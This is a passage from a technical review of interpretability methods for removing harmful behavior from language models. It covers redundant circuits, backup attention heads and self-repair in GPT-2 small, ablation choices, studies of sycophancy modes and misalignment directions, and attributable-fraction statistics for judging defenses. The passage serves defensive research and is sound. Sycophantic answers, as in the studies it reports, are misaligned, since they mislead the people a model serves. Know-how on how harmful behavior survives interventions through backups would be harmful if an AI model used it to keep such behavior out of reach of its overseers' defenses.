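Suppose two connections are interchangeable. When the search removes the first, the output doesn't change because the second still works, so the search discards the first. Removing the second then does change the output, because its substitute is gone, so the search keeps it. The finished circuit contains only one of the two, and which one depends on the order of the search. Faster methods miss both, because they estimate each connection's effect while all the others are intact. Searches by denoising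 have the same problem with AND, where the output needs both connections.

Chen and colleagues add a third type, the ADDER, in which contributions add up. Removing one connection weakens the effect and removing two weakens it further, so noising and denoising both find these connections. This suggests that connections that only noising finds belong to ANDs, those that only denoising finds belong to ORs, and those that both find belong to ADDERs.

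They tried this on GPT-2 small, a much older model, with three simple language tasks. In one, the model has to name the person who receives a drink in a short sentence about two people. The connections behaved much as expected from their labels. Removing one connection of an OR had little effect, while removing one connection of an AND did about as much damage as removing two. On the drink task, the ORs almost always linked components that do the same job, and the ANDs typically linked components that do different jobs.

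Adding denoising to the search made the circuits more complete. Deleting a circuit found by the combined search hurt the model's performance more than deleting an equally large one found by noising alone. The circuits also varied less between random seeds. For one search method on the drink task, two circuits of 5,000 connections differed in about 510 fewer connections on average when the search used both noising and denoising.

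A circuit's ability to perform the task alone hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the practical advantage hard to demonstrate. But the result is important for removing a behavior. A common check tests whether a circuit can reproduce the behavior alone. One branch of each OR is enough for that, so a circuit can pass with the other branches missing. Removing the behavior follows the logic of a blocking set and requires the opposite selection, with every branch of each OR but only one connection from each AND.

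The sorting is approximate. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about the same size. An ADDER can also act like an AND or an OR when answers count as harmful only past a cutoff, as with the two heads that each push an answer 0.6 of a unit toward misalignment.

### Three modes of sycophancy

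The two kinds of test gave very different results in *Gotta Catch them all*, a July 2026 study of sycophancy by Jain, Yost and Abdullah. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations with social pressure, such as a manager who wants sign-off on misleading results. The model answered each one in character as a person who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. It also answered as a balanced, honest person, to provide a baseline. For each motive, Jain and colleagues subtracted the baseline activations and found the main directions of the difference.

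They then injected a mode's directions into baseline runs and measured how much of the full shift toward that mode appeared. In a separate test, they removed a mode's directions from runs in which the model was playing that mode.

| | Warmth | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift recovered by injection (layer 18, 8 directions) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Necessity score under removal (layer 22, 32 directions) | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

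Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the modes redundantly, so it does not need these directions. Redundant encoding would be an OR, and the results fit that pattern. But the two rows use different measures, and the removal test was so narrow that it could give low scores even without redundancy.

The injection score is a share of the shift toward one mode. The necessity score is the change in next-token probabilities from removal, beyond the effect of removing random directions, as a fraction of the change from zeroing the whole layer. Zeroing a layer disrupts far more than sycophancy, including the layer's contributions to grammar and to following the situation, so a removal that eliminated all the sycophancy could score only a few percent. Jain and colleagues found that activations for the same situation under two personas had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

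The next token is also a poor indicator of sycophancy. In one situation, a doctor praises a patient who has unspoken worries about her treatment. The conflict-avoidant answer and the baseline answer both begin with "That's" and thank the doctor for being kind, but only the baseline answer goes on to raise the worries.

The removal also took place at only one layer and only at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers can still read the persona description earlier in the prompt. The behavior could then survive without a second mechanism, because the first one gets its input back a few layers later. The two tests also used different layers, but this is less of a problem because the necessity scores were even lower at layer 18, where the injections took place, all below 0.003.

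The injection results also vary in reliability, and only the approval directions are clearly sufficient. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, the approval score has a standard deviation of 0.34 across situations, while the other two have standard deviations of about 2.3. Conflict avoidance scored 1.53 with 4 directions instead of 8, and 0.12 with 16.

Jain and colleagues also removed attention heads in pairs. They call a pair redundant if removing both heads changes the output less than the two separate changes added together. Interchangeable heads should show the opposite, since removing either one changes the output little and removing both changes it a lot. For heads 10 and 11 of layer 22, the separate changes add up to 0.019 and the joint change is 0.004. Removing at least one of these heads alone must therefore have changed the output more than removing both, which suggests that they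 partly cancel each other out.

Some other pairs changed the output more together than separately, by a factor of up to 1.74. These pairs could still be ADDERs, because KL divergence, the measure of change, grows roughly with the square of a small push. Two equal pushes in the same direction would give a factor of about 2.

The study therefore leaves open whether the modes are redundant. A fairer test would remove the directions at every layer and token, let the model write full answers, and score them for sycophancy the same way as the injected runs. Jalal-Kamali removed a single direction at every layer and cut requests for clarification by more than half, so the extent of a removal may matter a good deal. Using one scale for both tests also helps. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for subject–verb agreement, measuring both necessity and sufficiency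 by how much the gap between two possible continuations changes.

A more direct way to look for redundancy is to delete a circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits for telling living things from lifeless ones. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing that could make this distinction. This is good evidence against a compact second circuit, though the search could have missed a substitute spread thinly over many connections.

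### What counts as removing a component

The result of even a careful removal test depends on the value that replaces the component. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons help produce the model's answers.

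Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' values with the ones they take on other capital questions, a method called resampling, and the effect vanished. The neurons have nearly the same value on every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average with a size of about 2.5. The model relies on this steady signal, but there is no evidence that it contains information about any particular capital.

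*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation substitutes the average and so removes only the variation. The choice between them should therefore matter little when the average is close to zero, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern. In five models with averages near zero, the drops in performance under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

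Different ablation methods can also produce effects of similar size. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from a Llama model reduced its performance on school math problems by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation.

Yavuz's neurons are like the oxygen in Pearl's fire. Oxygen is a component cause, and removing it puts the fire out, but swapping it for oxygen from another room doesn't. Likewise, resampling can't detect a condition that is the same in every run. Zero ablation can, but many harmless behaviors may also depend on that condition.

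The right method depends on the purpose. Zero ablation measures the effect of a defense that sets certain neurons to zero, but resampling is a better test of whether those neurons contain something specific to the harmful behavior.

The code also has to remove the right thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a natural way to program "zero this head" that instead overwrites part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed the heads' contributions together. On a simple copying task, this method's results had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The model also got 99.5% of these items right before any ablation, so a head could look unnecessary in a count of right answers if removing it lowered the model's confidence without changing its choice.

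### Different neurons, the same changed answer

Yavuz's second experiment follows up on a demonstration by the company Goodfire. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model, the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons in such a group are necessary, and used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. Answering this requires identifying the main character as Simba and then identifying Scar as the killer of Simba's father.

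For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. In three small models, this changed the preferred answer from the final one to the intermediate one on 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never changed it.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had 4 neurons in one model, 8 in another and 7 in the third. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer on 3 of the 10 questions that the full group flipped in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

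Changing either subset is enough to produce "Simba", so the two changes are redundant causes of the new answer. But changing either subset is also enough to lose "Scar", so the subsets are not backups for each other in producing "Scar". If they were, "Scar" would disappear only when both changed.

If "Scar" were a harmful answer, a defender could prevent it by changing either of the two separate flipping subsets. Each subset would be a blocking set for that question, at least with these replacement values.

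Most of these effects look like ADDERs with a cutoff. Adding up the effects of single neurons predicts the effects of whole subsets fairly well, and the answer flips once the total exceeds the model's original preference. When that preference is weak, many small subsets can each flip the answer, so two of them can easily share no neurons. Across the three models, flipping subsets with no shared neurons existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions on which the model had a weak preference and 4 of the 13 on which it had a strong one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the exact counts need a fresh test. Yavuz also identified these subsets from the model's preference between two first tokens and did not have the model write out an answer for each subset.

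## Mechanisms that take over when another is removed

Disabling one mechanism in a language model often changes how much another contributes, although the 1,000-run example assumed it would not. When researchers remove a component, later components can contribute more and restore part of the lost effect. A mechanism that hardly mattered in the intact model can then sustain the behavior.

### Two rocks and a bottle

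*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's throw is a backup that would have broken the bottle if she had missed. Philosophers call this second case preemption. In both cases, the bottle would still break if someone stopped Suzy from throwing.

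For two mechanisms in a model, A and B, the cases compare as follows:

| | Overdetermination | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| B's contribution while A works | full | little or none |
| B's contribution after A is removed | the same | much larger |
| Harmful answer without A | yes | yes |
| Harmful answer without B | yes | yes |
| Harmful answer without either | no | no |

The last three rows are identical, so removal tests that only record the behavior can't distinguish the two cases. A researcher has to look inside the model and compare B's contribution before and after removing A. A defender has to block both mechanisms either way, but the difference affects how B can be found, because B is already active in an overdetermined run, while a backup may show no activity until A is removed.

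Mueller argues that testing components one at a time misses redundant causes of both kinds, just as removing one head at a time misses both heads in an OR, where either is enough. This can happen when two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one barely lowers the third's activation. The two neurons can have different functions. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, while both make country names more likely. They would be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but not on a broader one.

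Mueller considers backups easier to find, since a researcher can remove the component already found and then test the others again. But a single removal reveals the first component only if its backup is imperfect. If component A has a backup B that replaces it completely, removing A doesn't change the behavior, and the researcher finds neither.

Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when a search covers so many components. Mueller replies that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the search would miss causes systematically. The second is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so even a redundant component should have a measurable effect. Mueller replies that the effect can still be very small, and that researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, so each component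 is still classed as either a cause or not.

Mueller still wants the field to keep the counterfactual idea of causation, in which the effect would not have happened without the cause, because researchers can rerun a model with one thing changed. They only need to interpret the results more carefully.

The objection about degrees has some merit. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had already found examples of backup in language models, but that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination, where several active components are each enough to produce the output, in a large one. Components that promote the same output usually act like ADDERs, meaning their effects add together, so researchers can detect each one on its own.

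Later work has found cases closer to overdetermination. Chen and colleagues identified OR connections in GPT-2 small, although an OR pattern fits backup as well as overdetermination. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found two early MLPs with overlapping functions in the same model. The model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing one MLP reduced its preference for valid years by 0.374, and removing the other reduced it by 0.517. Removing both reduced it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate reductions, 0.891. The two MLPs therefore partly substitute for each other. Each still had a clear effect alone, so a search that removed one component at a time would have detected both but underestimated their importance.

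### The drink task in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backup mechanisms in a language model are described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies indirect object identification, the drink task that Chen and colleagues later used. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A model assigns every token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The margin is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

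Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and later heads use this information to turn attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by changing only what each head passes directly to the output. This change didn't affect the other heads, so no backup head could compensate for it.

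They then removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated the search in the altered model, they found other heads that now wrote the right name to the output, and they called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mainly copy the name of the giver, "John".

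In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removals on their own prompts, where the margin was 2.57 with no heads removed. They replaced the heads' outputs with zero, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single effects on the margin | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
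| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage while the other is in place. Removing both does 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects, but about half of the original margin remains, and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right. If naming Mary were a harmful behavior, disabling the main mechanism and all its documented backups would leave much of it in place.

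Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. Without the name movers, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups make up for 1.11 of the loss, and the other heads, which nobody had labeled as backups, make up for 1.16, just over half of the total compensation.

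Part of the compensation probably comes from two heads that normally work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers because they lower the score of the name they attend to. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, removing the stronger one from the intact model raises the margin by 1.25. Once the name movers are gone, removing it lowers the margin by 0.27.

The backups contribute 0.57 in the intact model, so they are not fully dormant, and this real case lies between overdetermination and backup. They also respond gradually, with their output growing at every step when Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers a quarter at a time. To check that this response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their values from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

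Even with the backups included, the circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues proposed testing completeness by removing the same heads from the isolated circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should perform about equally well after any such removal. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole functional groups. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two margins differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

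### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They acknowledge that the name is not quite accurate, because sometimes only one head becomes more important and the compensation is incomplete on average.

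One study used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much the layer's output directly raises the score of the model's preferred answer, and how much that score falls when the layer is removed by replacing its output with one from a different prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less.

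In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect on ordinary text, removing single heads instead of whole layers. They define self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token, minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many of the later heads of several model families. It was usually partial, and for the same head it varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, the rest of the model more than made up for the loss, and its prediction improved.

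Some self-repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before a model computes token scores, it divides the activations by a number proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and this enlarges everything that remains. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, then with no other changes

change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in the head's direct contribution.

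Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and r is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. This loss is 0.19 smaller than the head's contribution, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they consider the figure only a rough indication.

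Self-repair can also come from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a removed head's contribution in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt.

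Rescaling and anti-erasure can make the effect of a removal surprisingly small without providing a second sufficient cause. A small effect alone therefore doesn't show that another mechanism can produce the behavior. In the anti-erasure example, the early component's net contribution was never more than 0.3, and there is no backup to block.

Newer models may have substantial anti-erasure. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighboring layers partly reverse each other's contributions during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The more a layer contributes, the more the next layer reverses, so removing part of a layer's output should also remove some of the correction that follows. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so findings about its name mover heads may not apply to these models.

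It is less clear why models have real backups. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers refine a draft of the answer, and that a head performs a task if no earlier head has already done it. As evidence, they report that backup name movers sometimes copy names on general text even in an intact model. These heads also start copying names when they receive the activations that the name movers normally read. But heads with some other basic functions, such as continuing a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

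If the suggestion is right, the same head could be the main cause of a behavior on some prompts and a backup on others.

### Finding a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find the components that become important once a known mechanism is gone. The researcher supplies the known mechanism, here the three name movers. The method then takes each remaining head in turn and measures the effect of removing it from the intact model. Next, it removes the name movers and measures the effect of removing the same head from this altered model. The head's score is the difference:

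score = effect of removing the head without the name movers − effect of removing it with them.

A head scores zero if it is equally important in both conditions or irrelevant in both. A backup scores high because removing it matters much more in the second condition. The method measures an effect as the variance of the changes in all the token scores, not just the two names' scores, with each token weighted by its original probability.

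Both conditions are needed because a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example, in which the output is

baseline + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w.

Here w is the contribution that produces the answer. The variable q is 1 while the main mechanism works and 0 after its removal, and b is 1 while the backup is in place and 0 after its removal. When q is 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup or adjusting it slightly changes nothing. The same is true of an irrelevant component, which doesn't appear in the formula but can have the same activation as the backup. When q is 0, however, the expression equals b, so removing the backup eliminates w.

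The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time (its activation, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of removing it), so other measurements could still identify backups. In GPT-2 small, the size of the backups' output tends to rise and fall with that of the name movers. A ranking based on this correlation alone, without removing any components, identifies the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation.

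Gong and colleagues tested whether the method could pick out the eight documented backups among 141 candidate heads. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| How the method ranks the heads | Probability that a backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
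| Best standard attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers, with nothing removed | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the best standard attribution method, that method reached 0.938. The result also depends on removing the right heads. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, gave an average of 0.40.

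Despite the figure of 0.941, only four of the method's top eight heads are documented backups, and only about six of its top 20 are. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't label. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the method's top eight heads at their intact values, and the margin fell by 0.90. It fell by 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead.

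The evidence from other mechanisms and models is weaker. Across 12 tests on four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, the scores agreed with a direct measure of compensation in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed a group of heads that continue repeated sequences, along with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. This always did more damage than removing the group along with ten random heads, 6.70 times as much on average. However, the best standard method, which uses only the intact model, reached 6.86 times as much. Conditional co-ablation therefore has a clear advantage for one well-documented group of backups, but not yet in general.

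The method also needs a known mechanism to start from, and it can find only the backups that respond when that mechanism is removed. A second mechanism that works independently, as in overdetermination, could get a low score if removing it has much the same effect whether or not the first is present. If either mechanism alone is enough to produce the behavior (a true OR), removing the second has a larger effect once the first is gone, so the method should find it. But the score alone would not distinguish a backup that responds to the removal from a mechanism that was already working independently.

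### Measuring interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues look for redundancy without starting from a known mechanism. They compare a prompt from the drink task, a, with a version that contains three unrelated names, a′, and therefore has no right answer. For any component M, they measure the margin Y in four runs: one on each prompt, and one on each prompt with M's value copied from the other. The interaction is

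INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

where Y(a, M(a′)), for example, is the margin on the original prompt when M has its value from the changed one. This has the same form as the easier test of whether two causes share a pie. The two causes here are the component's own value and everything that bypasses the component.

Rearranging the terms gives

effect of removing M = effect of activating M + INT.

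Because of the interaction, the removal test can greatly understate a head's effect. Activating head 9 in layer 9, one of the three name movers, raises the margin by 2.575, the most of any of the model's 144 heads. The interaction is −2.281, so removing the head lowers the margin by only 0.294, and it ranks twelfth by removal. Activating another name mover raises the margin by 1.085, but removing it also raises the margin, by 0.473. A researcher who relied on the removal test alone would conclude that this second head works against the right answer.

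The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar, because neither the component nor the rest of the model changes much. On a subject–verb agreement task where the prompts differ in one word, GPT-2 small's heads rank nearly the same by activation and by removal, with a correlation of 0.996. On the drink task, the correlation is about 0.51 in the same model and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Close agreement between the two tests may therefore reflect the similarity of the prompts rather than a lack of redundancy.

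A negative interaction shows that a component contributes less when the rest of the model is working normally, but not which other components are responsible. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed components together and checked whether removing one had a larger effect once another was gone. All four backups that behave like name movers have negative interactions, but only one became more important without the name movers. The effect of removing it grew by 0.10, while the effects of removing the other three changed by at most 0.02.

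The largest changes were in heads that behave differently from the name movers. For a backup that copies both names, the effect of removal grew from 0.05 to 0.31. A backup that mainly copies "John" had lowered the margin by 0.36, but raised it by 0.24 once the name movers were removed. Searching only for heads that resemble the main mechanism would have missed this backup, even though its contribution changed the most.

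This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the 0.941 that Gong and colleagues report for the same eight heads, because the two papers measure different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the margin between two names, while Gong and colleagues measure changes in the scores of all tokens. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect in Gong and colleagues' measure lies in the difference between the two names, so a head could gain importance by that measure and hardly affect the margin. The 0.941 also depends only on the order of the heads, so even a very small gain counts if most other heads gain less.

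The papers also use different replacement values. Gong and colleagues set removed heads to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues use values from the prompt with unrelated names. This difference is probably not the main reason the papers disagree, because conditional co-ablation still reached 0.961 when Gong and colleagues used values from other runs. Applying both measures to the same removals would show how much of the disagreement remains.

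A measure that covers all tokens helps defenders find candidate backup mechanisms, since it can detect a backup even when they don't know how it will affect the output. But it also picks up changes unrelated to the harmful behavior, so defenders still have to remove each candidate together with the main mechanism and count the remaining harmful runs.

Removing more components doesn't always reduce a behavior further. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the drink circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed.

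## The share of a behavior that an intervention removes

Counts of the harmful runs left after an intervention are hard to compare across studies, because some models misbehave far more often than others to begin with. The fraction removed puts the results on one scale:

fraction removed = (rate without the intervention − rate with it) / rate without it.

In the 1,000-run example, the model produces 200 harmful runs with no intervention, 110 when researchers block mechanism A, and 150 when they block mechanism B. Blocking A therefore removes 45% of the harmful behavior, and blocking B removes 25%. Blocking both removes all of it.

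Levin proposed the measure in 1953 for studies of cancer. *Improving the estimation of the burden of risk factors* gives his formula as the disease rate in the whole population minus the rate among unexposed people, all divided by the rate in the whole population. Most epidemiologists call this measure the population attributable fraction. Faustini and Davoli (2020), in *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*, explain that Greenland and Robins renamed it the excess fraction to distinguish it from the etiologic fraction.

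Levin's formula relies on people who happen to be unexposed, and they may differ from exposed people in other ways. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) study the resulting bias in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*. In the 1,000-run example, mechanism A is not complete in 850 runs, and 50 of these (5.9%) are harmful. Comparing 5.9% with the overall rate of 20% suggests that A accounts for 71% of the behavior, but blocking A removes only 45%. The comparison overstates A's share because B is complete in 40% of the runs that complete A and in only 6% of the others. In *Handling time-dependent exposures and confounders when estimating attributable fractions*, Steen, Morzywołek and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction between hospital patients who die with an infection and those who die from it. Researchers who study models can avoid the problem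 by rerunning the same inputs with A blocked.

The fractions for different causes need not add up to 100%. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that they usually add up to more, since preventing any one component of a sufficient cause can prevent the case. If a harmful answer needs two attention heads, removing either one removes 100% of the behavior, so the two fractions add up to 200%. When causes are redundant, the fractions can add up to less than 100%. Blocking A alone removes 45% of the behavior and blocking B alone removes 25%, for a total of 70%. The remaining 30% are the 60 overdetermined runs, which are prevented only by blocking both.

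### The fraction belongs to an intervention

Levine mainly objects that epidemiologists often calculate the fraction for an exposure without saying how anyone would remove it. Changes in diet and exercise, liposuction and gene therapy could all make obesity rarer, but they would prevent different numbers of deaths. The share of deaths that removing obesity would prevent is therefore unclear until somebody specifies the method.

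The same is true of a direction or a set of heads in a language model. Some of the experiments described earlier give the following fractions:

| Intervention | Rate without it | Rate with it | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the output of five heads, finance model (Haseeb and Tahir) | 50.7% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Same intervention, extreme-sports model | 41.7% | 11.1% | 73% |
| Same intervention, medical model | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% |
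| Turning up the assistant feature (Vetter and colleagues) | 22.92% | 1.67% | 93% |
| Ablating the model's own misalignment direction (Li and colleagues) | 4.48% | 1.30% | 71% |
| Ablating a sister model's direction (Li and colleagues) | 4.48% | 15.28% | −241% |

The share of a behavior that an intervention removes doesn't show how much harm remains. Interventions removed similar shares of the misaligned answers from Haseeb and Tahir's finance model and Li and colleagues' model, but one still gives such answers in 12.5% of runs and the other in 1.3%. Papers should report the rates before and after the intervention along with the share removed.

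The last row is negative because the ablation made misaligned answers more common. Webster (2022), in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, reads a small negative value as the share of cases that the intervention adds. Large negative values are harder to interpret, because the fraction can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit. In such cases Webster suggests dividing by the other rate, here the rate with the ablation, which gives a change of 71% instead of 241%. It is probably clearer to say that misaligned answers became 3.4 times as common.

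### Running the comparison

To estimate the fraction removed, researchers should first draw a random sample of inputs from the target distribution and fix the judge's instructions and cutoffs. They then run every input through three versions of the model: one left alone, one with the intervention, and one with a random intervention of the same kind and size. If they used some inputs to find the component that the intervention targets, they should test the intervention on others.

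The random arm tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect, so it is informative only if the random intervention disturbs the model. When Jalal-Kamali removed a random direction from Llama 3.3 70B, the wording changed in 42 of 50 answers on one set of items and 44 of 50 on another, but the rate of clarifying questions stayed nearly the same. Using several random interventions, as Haseeb and Tahir did with ten random sets of heads, is better than using one, because a single random choice may be unusually mild or damaging.

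If the model samples its answers, each input needs several runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty: which prompts the researchers happened to pick and which answers the model happened to give. With n prompts and K answers to each,

variance of the estimated rate = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Extra answers reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where the prompts' rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, taking two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, so after a handful of answers per prompt, adding prompts is better.

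Vetter and colleagues' 240 answers came from only eight questions. They give a fairly precise rate for those eight, but much weaker evidence about other questions. Treating all 240 as independent would make the error bars too small. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

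Even the correct formula can understate uncertainty in small experiments, because Miller bases error bars on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such error bars are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items. Most of the experiments in the table used far fewer prompts than that.

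Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce the noise, unless the researchers want to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. In one of Miller's examples, switching to a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most likely token, raises a model's average score on true-or-false questions from 67% to 75%. The effect on a rare behavior can be much larger. If a harmful answer depends on one token that has a probability of 20% on every prompt, and a harmless token has the other 80%, the harmful rate is 20% with ordinary sampling and zero with greedy decoding.

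### Prompts that have already produced harm

Testing a defense by rerunning prompts that have produced harmful answers will usually show fewer harmful answers, even if the defense does nothing.

Suppose 100 prompts produce harmful answers in 80% of runs and another 400 do so in 10%. If researchers run each prompt once, they can expect 80 harmful answers from the first group and 40 from the second. If they then rerun only those 120 prompts on the same unchanged model, they can expect 64 harmful answers from the first group and 4 from the second, or 68 in total. The apparent fraction removed is 43%, because many of the 120 prompts produced harmful answers the first time by chance.

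Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) gives an example from a health plan's chronically ill members. The most expensive fifth of patients cost an average of about $20,000 to $27,000 in one year, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next. No program to manage their diseases was running at the time. If one had been, the company could easily have credited it with the savings.

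Linden's preferred remedy is a randomized control group, which regresses as much as the treated group. In language model experiments, the untouched model serves as the control if the researchers run it again and discard the runs they used to choose the prompts. If the untouched model gives 68 harmful answers on the second pass and the defended model gives 34, the defense removed 50% of them. Comparing 34 with the original 120 would have given 72%. Linden also suggests selecting cases by the average of several earlier measurements, which reduces the regression but doesn't eliminate it.

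Greedy decoding avoids this kind of regression, because an unchanged model gives the same answer each time. But if every chosen prompt drew a harmful answer before the intervention, the test still can't detect answers that the intervention turns from harmless to harmful.

### Harmful runs removed and newly caused

The fraction removed is a net figure:

fraction removed = (harmful runs prevented − harmful runs newly caused) / harmful runs without the intervention.

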